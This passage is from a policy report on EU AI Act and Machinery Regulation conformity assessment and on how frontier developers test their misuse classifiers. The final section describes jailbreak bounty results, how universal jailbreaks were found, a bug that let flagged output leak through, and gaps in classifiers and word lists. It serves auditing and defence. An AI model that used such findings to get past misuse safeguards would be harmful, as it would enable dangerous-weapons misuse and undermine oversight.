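| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law prescribes |

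A public supervisor replaces the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. The 2026 amendments moved machinery from the product group to a separate regime.

The Act calls an assessment done by the provider itself internal control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that it developed the system as documented. Nobody outside the provider has to see any of this before the system goes on sale. A provider that later substantially modifies the system has to repeat the assessment, but changes it planned in advance for a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications.

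If no standard exists, a biometrics company must have its system assessed by a notified body, but the provider of the benefits classifier still assesses its own system, even though it has no standard to follow either.

Defenders of self-assessment can point to the Act's preamble, which calls it suitable for an initial phase because professional certifiers have mostly worked on product safety. The provider also knows its system and data better than an outside assessor does. And there may not be enough assessors. If 2,000 systems each needed two people for six weeks, the work would occupy more than 500 people for a year. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses, but it must consider both how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo already considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive,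 and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the latest changes more cosmetic than real. Outside assessment for every system would add to those demands.

Critics object that the provider profits from passing a test for which it chooses the metric, the pass mark and the cases. The provider also decides whether its system is high-risk. If it concludes that an Annex III system isn't, it must document its reasons and register the system, but the 2026 amendments reduced the information it must register. Authorities can demand documents and logs later, perhaps after the system has harmed people. One banking case supports the critics, since Industrial Bank of Korea certified that it complied with New York's monitoring rule when it did not.

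Instead of requiring outside assessment of every system, authorities could pick 5% of self-assessed systems at random and examine them as thoroughly as a notified body would. The 2,000 systems in the example would then require about 26 people. Every provider would know that an outsider might read its file. These checks wouldn't catch most faulty systems before sale, but they would show how reliable self-assessment is, which the Commission needs to know before deciding whether to extend outside review.

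### The new dates

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU's stated reasons include late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

The duties apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit before that date, it can keep selling others of the same type and model under the same exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender's credit score has no such deadline.

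The benefits office could therefore buy its classifier in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied. It isn't clear whether retraining the classifier on new claims would count as a significant change in design. If it does, the provider has a reason not to retrain, even when newer data would make the classifier more accurate.

### Judging error rates without finished standards

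The law presumes that a provider that follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then, only one standard was in place and the rest were still in development.

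The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management and corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, which requires written procedures for testing, among other things. CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's publication in July, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. adamleonsmith's commentary on the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not fit the Act closely enough to serve the same purpose. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can't rely on that certificate for the presumption of conformity.

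EN 18286 can help an assessor check that a provider has a testing procedure and follows it. The standard applies to every sector, so it could hardly set one acceptable error rate for both a benefits classifier and a surgical robot. The Act doesn't set one either, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy. The unfinished standards may likewise specify how to measure errors and leave the acceptable rate to each provider.

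Where standards don't yet cover a requirement, the provider must set out how it will meet that requirement by other means, and an assessor can check whether the evidence shows that it has. Suppose the provider set an advance limit of 5% on the share of honest claims its classifier flags. In a test of 1,000 honest claims, the classifier flags 42, or 4.2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.1% to 5.6%, so the true rate could be above the limit. The same rate in a test of 10,000 honest claims would be good evidence that the classifier meets the limit.

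The assessor should also look at groups within the sample. If 60 of the 1,000 claims came from people with no fixed address and the classifier flagged nine of them, the rate for that group is 15%, compared with 3.5% for everyone else. Even with so few cases, the lower end of the group's interval is about 8%, which is above the 5% limit. The provider has to report performance for particular groups "when appropriate", but the Act doesn't specify whether the limit must hold for each of them.

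More testing can't show whether 5% was a sensible limit, because that is a question of adequacy. In a city with 200,000 honest claims a year, an error rate of 4.2% means investigators check 8,400 people who did nothing wrong. That may be tolerable if a check delays payment by two days, but not if it stops the rent money for three months. The Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable, and under internal control the provider decides first.

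## The EU Machinery Regulation: outside examination of learned safety components

Under the AI Act, the company that builds a benefits classifier will assess its own work. EU law is stricter about learned software that protects people from machines. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) requires a notified body to examine at least some of this software before sale, even if the manufacturer has followed every available standard.

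### A light curtain and a camera

A metal press can crush a hand, so factories often put a light curtain in front of it. The curtain is a row of infrared beams, and the press stops if anything breaks one. A tester can push a thin rod through every part of the curtain and confirm that the press stops each time. The safe distance is also easy to calculate. If a hand moves at 2 metres a second and the press takes 0.25 seconds to stop, the curtain has to be at least half a metre from the moving parts.

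This simple rule has gaps. The curtain stops the press whether a hand or a sheet of metal breaks a beam. A person who has stepped through the curtain and is standing beside the press no longer breaks a beam, so the curtain doesn't detect them.

A camera system might solve both problems. Its manufacturer could train a classifier on 200,000 pictures of factory floors, and the press would stop whenever the classifier recognised a person nearby. But nobody can tell from reading the weights whether the classifier will recognise someone kneeling to pick up a bolt. If analysing each picture takes another 0.2 seconds, the system also has to spot the hand 0.9 metres away.

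Both devices are safety components under the Regulation if their manufacturers sell them separately. A safety component is a physical or digital part that performs a safety function. Its failure would endanger people, but the machine can run without it.

### Which components go to a notified body

Annex I of the Regulation lists the riskier products in two parts. A notified body must always assess products in Part A, by examining a sample of the design, each unit, or the manufacturer's whole quality system. Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in.

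Part B includes devices that detect people, such as light curtains. The manufacturer of a Part B product can do the assessment itself if it follows harmonised standards specific to that type of product that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body too. For products in neither part, the manufacturer always does the assessment.

A camera that uses hand-written rules to detect people can qualify for self-assessment, unlike a self-evolving camera. This may not help much at first. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the Commission is carrying over existing standards, with restrictions where they don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. Even an ordinary light curtain may need assessment by a notified body if no standard yet covers its protection against tampering.

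The Regulation puts a type of product that poses serious risks in Part A if, for example, it lacks harmonised standards or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both reasons plausibly apply to learned detectors. The Commission can move a type of product to Part B later, so outside assessment could become optional once good standards exist. The Part A criteria seem better than the AI Act's test of who wrote the rules, because they depend on how well anyone knows how to check the product.

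Part A covers learned software only if the software ensures a safety function. A learned program that plans a robot arm's movements could swing the arm into someone, but it probably falls outside Part A because its job is to move parts. A notified body may therefore examine the camera that guards the arm but not the program that creates the danger.

The second limit applies to machines with a built-in learned system. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, advises that the notified body should assess only that system, not the whole machine. The notified body could correctly find that a camera recognises people within 0.2 seconds, but the manufacturer could still mount the camera where people come into view too late.

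### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Most manufacturers train a model, fix its weights and then sell it, so it matters a great deal whether the term covers a model that no longer learns.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that the Regulation's term "self-evolving behaviour" covers models that stop learning before sale, because the risk comes from behaviour that was learned rather than programmed, whenever the learning took place. Intertek sells certification, so it would benefit from this reading. Mahler's *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024) takes the term to mean self-learning and gives the example of a robot that improves its route as it meets obstacles, but it doesn't discuss models that stop learning before sale.

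The wording favours the narrow reading, in which only systems that keep learning count as self-evolving. One recital describes machinery that "can learn to perform new actions", and Annex III requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour. If every trained model counted, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning".

The rule's purpose favours the broad reading. Another recital, which Mahler quotes, justifies stricter treatment partly by "data dependency" and "opacity", and a frozen classifier has both. The narrow reading might also leave very few learned products in Part A. Annex III forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules where this could create a hazard, so a manufacturer would struggle to sell a safety detector that keeps learning on the factory floor.

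| Safety component | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | Manufacturer, if standards cover everything | Same |
| Camera with hand-written rules | Manufacturer, if standards cover everything | Same |
| Camera with a frozen classifier | Manufacturer, if standards cover everything | Notified body |
| Crane load monitor with a frozen model | Probably the manufacturer | Notified body |
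| Camera that keeps learning after sale | Notified body | Notified body |

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reported in August that harmonised standards on AI in machinery were not yet available. Without them, the frozen camera has to go to a notified body under either reading. The dispute matters most for the crane monitor. Annex I doesn't list load monitors, so under the narrow reading its manufacturer could probably assess it alone, with or without a standard.

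The experts drafting the Commission's guide to the Regulation have struggled with this subject. Their subgroup on AI safety functions had 41 members in November 2025 (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025). By the following April, its leader had written a base text for comment because of the "wide variety of positions", according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). The group had still not fully approved the draft in October, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page the compliance software company last updated on 11 November 2026. The Commission has published four other chapters, on subjects such as seat belts and vibration. The guide won't be binding, so a court could later reject the narrow reading even if a manufacturer had relied on it.

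### Fixed limits in the control system requirements

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III sets requirements for control systems. The manufacturer has to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. Three further requirements apply to self-evolving systems that work with some autonomy:

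- They must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- They must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, which has to be kept for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.

The first requirement makes a fixed limit around a learned system almost necessary. If a learned program controls a robot arm in a cell 3 metres wide, for example, the manufacturer could add a separate controller that cuts the power when the arm reaches the edge. An auditor could check that controller without understanding the program. The Regulation doesn't require this design, and a manufacturer could instead try to show that the program alone keeps the arm inside the cell. But complying with a fixed limit is much easier, because "must not" allows no error rate and passing a test can only show that failures are rare.

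Someone still has to define the space a robot works in, and Mahler points out that the user often chooses the robot's tasks and working area, and may change them or fit a new arm. The Regulation leaves these problems to future standards. For machines that drive themselves, it lets the manufacturer choose between a fixed zone and the ability to detect obstacles, depending on the risk assessment. In Mahler's example, a hospital could confine a transport robot to the pharmacy wing, while a robot in the public corridors would need to detect people. The Regulation therefore allows detection, which may be learned, where a fixed boundary would make the machine useless.

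A movement limit also doesn't protect against a safety camera's most dangerous mistake, failing to see a hand. The press then closes on the hand while performing its defined task in its defined space. The Regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, but a quarter of a second is too little time for a person to press it.

The records would help after an accident. The machine must also log which versions of its safety software have been installed, and keep each entry for five years. Fourteen months after an injury, an inspector could therefore identify the weights the camera was using, but the data behind its decision might be gone. Authorities can demand source code where they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software written so that it is "understandable to humans", which describes a light curtain's program much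 better than a classifier's weights. However, authorities can also demand any other documents they need to establish compliance.

### Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct requirements

A learned safety component would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In July 2026, before the AI Act's requirements had begun to apply, the European Union decided that they would not apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as training data, accuracy, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties start for other regulated products. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards where these exist.

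The new AI requirements will cover only systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component is high-risk only if the product it belongs to must undergo third-party assessment. Under the narrow reading of "self-evolving", the crane monitor would therefore probably be subject to neither notified-body assessment nor the new AI requirements.

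The EU argues for the change on the grounds that the two laws might overlap and that machinery needs simpler rules. Mahler found overlaps in 2024, when both laws required human oversight and record-keeping but set different periods for keeping the records. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. At the expert group's April meeting, some participants also wanted any additions to Annex I balanced by a review of what could be removed.

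The main risk is that the replacement for the AI Act's requirements will be late or weak. EUROGIP cautions that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. If the Commission misses the date, machinery will have no specific requirements on training data, whereas the AI Act's would have applied automatically, and the EU's record on AI standards is not encouraging. But the general safety requirements and the duty to use a notified body for self-evolving components both start in January 2027, the latter more than eighteen months before the AI Act's duties would have. The change would therefore do little harm if the Commission delivers on time.

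### What notified bodies would have to test

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises its members that a body assessing learned components should be able to check the AI Act's high-risk requirements and should meet some of the Act's conditions for notified bodies, but doesn't need full designation under the Act. This advice predates the July change, so its legal basis is now uncertain, although the bodies will need the expertise either way. The organisation's February 2026 directory lists permanent groups for presses, woodworking machines and safety components in general, but none for machine learning. This is only weak evidence of a shortage, since individual bodies may employ specialists. The two guidance sheets on learned components cover who may assess them and what to include, but don't specify how many people a camera has to recognise, or in which postures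 and lighting.

The number of tests needed could be very large. Suppose a worker reaches into a press 2,000 times a shift, and the camera must hold the press still each time. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent tests without a miss would support a claim that the camera misses fewer than one reach in 10,000. That could still mean a miss every five shifts. At 220 shifts a year, the body would need about 26 million independent tests without a miss to support a claim of less than one miss in twenty years. Video doesn't easily provide that many, because thirty pictures of the same hand in one second are far from independent.

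A notified body can't rely on this kind of testing alone, so it would have to consider what else stops the press when the camera fails. The manufacturer could use the camera only to slow the press when someone approaches, and keep a light curtain to stop it. If the camera missed someone, they would lose some of the safety margin, but the curtain would still protect their hand.

This design might also keep the camera out of Part A, if the curtain provides all the protection the law requires and the camera merely saves time. Manufacturers would then have an incentive to put a conventional safeguard around a learned one, though the Regulation wouldn't require it. A manufacturer could abuse this by describing a camera as a convenience when workers depend on it. The notified bodies' guidance already deals with a similar problem. A guard that the law doesn't require must still meet every requirement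 for guards, because a worker may trust it and not bother to switch off the power. The law defines a guard as a physical barrier, so a camera isn't one, but workers could come to trust it in the same way.

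## Misuse classifiers on frontier AI models: how they are tested and who can check

Some people try to fool the safeguards on AI models, so companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, run misuse classifiers. These block requests and answers that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon. The companies test the classifiers partly by paying people to attack them. Some of the published results are detailed, but outsiders can repeat very little of the testing.

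### From a written policy to a blocked answer

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. A separate classifier adds another barrier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, builds one.

Staff first write a policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that lists the kinds of content to block and to allow. The version for chemical weapons lists purifying restricted chemicals as blocked and explaining high-school chemistry as allowed. A language model then writes many requests and answers for each category, and software adds translated and reworded versions. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples and on harmless requests from contractors.

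In the 2025 design, one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier gives a score predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. The system can't take back words the user has already seen, so the highest score at any point determines whether the answer is stopped. A long harmless answer therefore has more chances to be stopped by mistake than a short one.

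To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues first capped how many harmless conversations the classifiers could block. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points in one public collection of longer chats. Within those caps, they chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks and accepted the miss rate that resulted. The bank that flagged 0.5% of accounts because its analysts could handle 1,000 alerts set its threshold in a similar way. An auditor should ask both the bank and the classifiers' developers whether the remaining misses are acceptable.

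People can also review what the classifiers flag. Anthropic's post on the same research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says that in real use the company could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and then update the classifiers. This makes each block more useful, because an attacker usually needs many attempts.

### Word lists compared with classifiers

The obvious rule-based alternative, a list of forbidden words, would often misjudge requests, because the danger depends on what the person wants to do and how much detail the answer gives, which a single word rarely shows. A company that blocked every message containing "anthrax" would turn away a farmer asking when to vaccinate cattle and a student writing about the letters posted to American politicians in 2001. It would also miss a dangerous request that described the bacterium without naming it.

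The best published comparisons come from a related task, removing dangerous documents from the text that developers use to train a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 biology terms. A language model picked the terms from 15,231 scientific papers, so the list is a readable rule written by a machine, like Rudin's list for predicting arrests. The filter caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% to 58% of its flags were correct, depending on the test set. The 98% figure is probably too high, because many of the test documents came from the same collection of papers as the terms.

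The researchers then had a learned classifier review the flagged documents in the last stage of training, and kept those it approved. They compared the resulting models on questions about biology relevant to weapons and on general knowledge. For both filtered models in the table, they had used only the word list in the earlier, much longer stage.

| Filter in the last stage | Documents removed in that stage | Score on weapons-related biology | Score on general knowledge |
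|---|---|---|---|
| None at either stage | 0% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 9.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 5.0% | 30.4% | 57.9% |

With the classifier, the filter removed about half as many documents as without it, and the model ended up with almost as little dangerous knowledge. Each row describes one model, so the small differences may be due to chance. The large drop from the first row to the other two is less likely to be.

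Anthropic's researchers compared six methods on a similar task. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, measured them by F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A recall of 98% with a precision of 58%, for instance, gives an F1 of about 0.73. The best method, a large language model given the written policy as instructions, scored 0.96, and a much smaller classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The researchers left a list of dangerous names out of this comparison because they had designed it to catch only part of the harm. Adding the list to the trained classifier brought no consistent improvement on real documents. They suggest the classifier may already have caught most of the harmful documents containing those names.

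The large model had a higher F1 score than the small classifier on documents that language models wrote for the test. On real documents, however, using it as a second check after the small classifier gave worse results than using the small classifier alone. The researchers think real documents differ from the synthetic ones. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in instructions and easier to teach with examples. An auditor should therefore be wary of a high score on synthetic data, even when the test set is large.

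Word lists can also have obvious gaps. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a list of 795 English terms for finding text about cybersecurity, which missed relevant text in other languages. Anyone who read the list could have predicted this, which is an advantage of a readable rule.

None of these filters was tested against someone trying to get past it. Researchers writing old biology papers had no reason to avoid the listed terms, but a user who knows the list does. The comparisons therefore probably overstate how well word lists would work on users' requests. They do support using a word list as a first step, so that the classifier runs only on suspicious material. But this has the same drawback as triaging a bank's alerts, because the classifier never receives what the list missed.

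### Anthropic's tests in 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the system, and 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all of them. A language model graded the answers against those of a model without safeguards, and an answer with at least half as much detail counted as a success.

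None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refuses that many requests can be expected to stop many attacks, so the result doesn't show that a usable product would be as safe.

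Anthropic then built a more usable version of the classifiers to block chemical weapons misuse. On synthetic attack prompts, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. These are good results, but the attack prompts were fixed, so the test didn't measure how well the classifiers stop an attacker who changes tactics after a refusal.

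In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past the system on all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

Anthropic argues that the public test was easier than a real attack. Participants immediately learned whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have repaired them. Both points are fair, but determined attackers could spend much longer than a week, and some would have enough expertise to judge the answers themselves.

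Critics also questioned the focus on universal jailbreaks. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by it, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reason that someone without expertise needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting all ten is

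0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

An attacker who already knows eight steps needs only two answers, and has a 36% chance of getting both. The universal standard is therefore reasonable for novices but too lenient for people with some training. Results for each question help assess the risk from both kinds of attacker, and Sharma and colleagues report them. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest.

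The first test also exposed an ordinary programming error. One report seemed to have succeeded on every question, but the classifier had flagged the answers and the fixed instruction to stop had failed, letting up to 128 more tokens through. An auditor could have found this conformance failure by feeding the system answers that were certain to raise a flag and checking that nothing followed.

### The 2026 successor

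*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four designs. The first resembles the 2025 system. The second uses one classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The third adds an initial screening classifier that needs less computing power and passes on only suspicious exchanges. The fourth, the production version, replaces this screening classifier with a probe, a small formula applied to the guarded model's internal calculations.

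In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
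| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in computation from the second design, which used the most, to the production version. The reduction from the first design is still nearly 29-fold.

The improvement in security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. At the first design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one, but this assumes that attempts are independent, and testers learn from each failure. The tests also used different guarded models and sometimes different questions. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first, so the newer designs are probably better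 as a group. There is much less evidence that the production version is the best of them.

Nobody in the paid programme found a way to make the two-stage design answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. According to a footnote, however, expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. This is another reason for caution, because a clean result from one group of attackers doesn't rule out success by a more skilled one.

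The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a December 2025 trial in which Anthropic ran the production version on real traffic without letting it block anything. It is the share of all traffic that the classifiers would have refused. It isn't quite a false positive rate, because some of those requests may really have been dangerous. It doesn't measure recall either, because nobody knows how many dangerous requests were in the other 99.95%.

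The probe shows why a simple formula can still be impossible to read. It multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results, just as an old-fashioned credit score adds up points for income and age. But a probe that reads every layer of a mid-sized open model would take in about 188,000 numbers, and none of them has a name like "income". If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the final score is

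0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (second classifier's score).

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores for attacks correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Yang's written rules complemented a language-model judge in a similar way, but the probe results suggest that a second safeguard can make different mistakes without being readable, perhaps just by using different information.

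### Figures from OpenAI and for open classifiers

OpenAI's April 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for the o3 and o4-mini models reports a test of a monitor for biological danger. Testers spent about 1,000 hours attacking the models and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. The monitor missed four of these when OpenAI replayed them through it, for a recall of 98.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 0.4% to 3.3%. OpenAI acknowledges that a replay doesn't include attackers who change their approach after a block, and relies on human monitoring to deal with them.

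OpenAI has also used a two-stage design in which, as Cunningham and colleagues quote it, the first classifier decides only whether the content is about biology. The system's recall therefore depends on both stages. If the first stage wrongly dismissed 5% of dangerous conversations as unrelated to biology, and the second caught 98.7% of the rest, the system would catch about 93.8%. An auditor should ask for the recall of the whole system.

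Outsiders can test open classifiers. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports results for three on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 73.6% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. The two smaller classifiers caught 70.8% and 77.1% of the harmful prompts.

Llama Guard's precision was 99.3% when nine in ten prompts were harmful, but it would be about 1.5% if one in 1,000 were. The test covered many kinds of harm, so it doesn't show that Llama Guard is worse than Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers at spotting biological weapons. Llama Guard's advantage is that anyone who doubts the figures can download it and rerun the test.

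### Who can check the developers' figures

Most published figures on the companies' own classifiers come from the companies themselves. Their reports can be long but incomplete. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in a September 2026 essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

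Governments do some testing of their own. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart for attacking versions of their system. The UK institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps, in which a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion. The first step is the most useful to an auditor, who can't judge whether a miss rate of 1% is acceptable until someone has committed to a standard. The institute lists the discovery of new ways around safeguards as one reason to test again.

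The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a worked example that connects such tests to a decision about release. The developer estimates how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards, then uses a model to estimate how many would give up and how much risk remains. This is a better basis for a decision than a count of failed attacks. But the second estimate is about how would-be terrorists behave, and there is very little data on that.

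Government testers see more than the public does, and they don't publish everything they learn. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that when the British programme began, the institute planned to keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and to publish only selected results. It did not intend its tests to certify a system as safe. Confidential methods make it harder for a developer to prepare for the test, but they also prevent outsiders from judging whether the test was hard enough.

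The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, lists filters on inputs and outputs as possible safeguards. Developers that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Act itself allows the European Commission to evaluate a model and request access to it.

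California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require them to use any. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. An employee who knew that a classifier's published recall was wrong could therefore reveal an error that readers of the document might not detect.

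| Arrangement | Outside access to the safeguard | What the result still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Company report | None | The company's choice of tests and of what to publish |
| Public attack test | Requests and answers | The company's questions and grading |
| UK government testing | Yes | Cooperation from the company, and methods that stay confidential |
| EU Code of Practice | Usually, for outside evaluators | The company's willingness to sign, and the exceptions |
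| SB 53 | Not required | The company's own account, which must not be misleading |
| Evaluators based inside the company | Similar to an employee's | The company's consent, unless a law requires access |

The last arrangement is new. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and given them "employee-like access". They could in principle see failed tests left out of published reports and check whether the classifier in use is the one the company tested.

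In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop quotes him as saying the company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard" it believes more capable models require. In the same essay, he announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model.

The pause is good evidence that a developer can find its own classifiers inadequate and accept a commercial cost. It also illustrates how little outsiders can verify. The quoted passage gives no miss rate, no required standard and no measure of the shortfall, so readers can't tell whether the classifiers got worse, the models became more dangerous or the company became stricter. When Anthropic ends the pause, readers will need those figures to judge whether the decision was justified.

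In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his call for mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. A company would then no longer decide whether an outsider tests its safeguards. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also argues that following such a law should not shield a company from liability. That seems sensible for misuse classifiers in particular, because a company could learn of a serious weakness soon after passing an official test.

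Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits that would go beyond testing. For a misuse classifier, auditors could ask how many attack campaigns the company ran and whether it published only the best one.

### Is the written policy an inspectable rule?

Sharma and colleagues point out that people can learn what the classifiers are meant to do by reading the constitution. This is useful, and the bank in the earlier example had no equivalent, because its classifier learned from 40,000 verdicts with no written standard behind them. But the constitution is a specification for the classifier, which doesn't use it after training.

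Reading the policy is a good way to find omissions. If the policy covers only chemical weapons, an auditor has no reason to expect the classifier to catch requests about viruses. The auditor could also ask an expert whether the policy omits any dangerous step or permits too much content. They can discuss whether the policy is adequate without access to the weights.

A more detailed policy makes this easier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an open classifier, argues that a list of broad harm categories doesn't specify where the boundary lies. The classifier's policy therefore also describes legitimate uses close to each harm, such as journalism and support for victims. The developers fix the policy before generating any examples and divide each area into narrow subcategories. An auditor can then count the training and test examples in each one. A subcategory with no examples is a warning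 sign, as is a money-laundering risk for which a bank's model has no features, but having many examples doesn't guarantee good performance.

An auditor can't tell from the policy how the classifier will treat a particular request. A language model wrote the training examples based on its own interpretation of each category, and the classifier then generalised from them in ways nobody chose. Even a model given the policy may apply it badly, as Chen and colleagues found with real documents.

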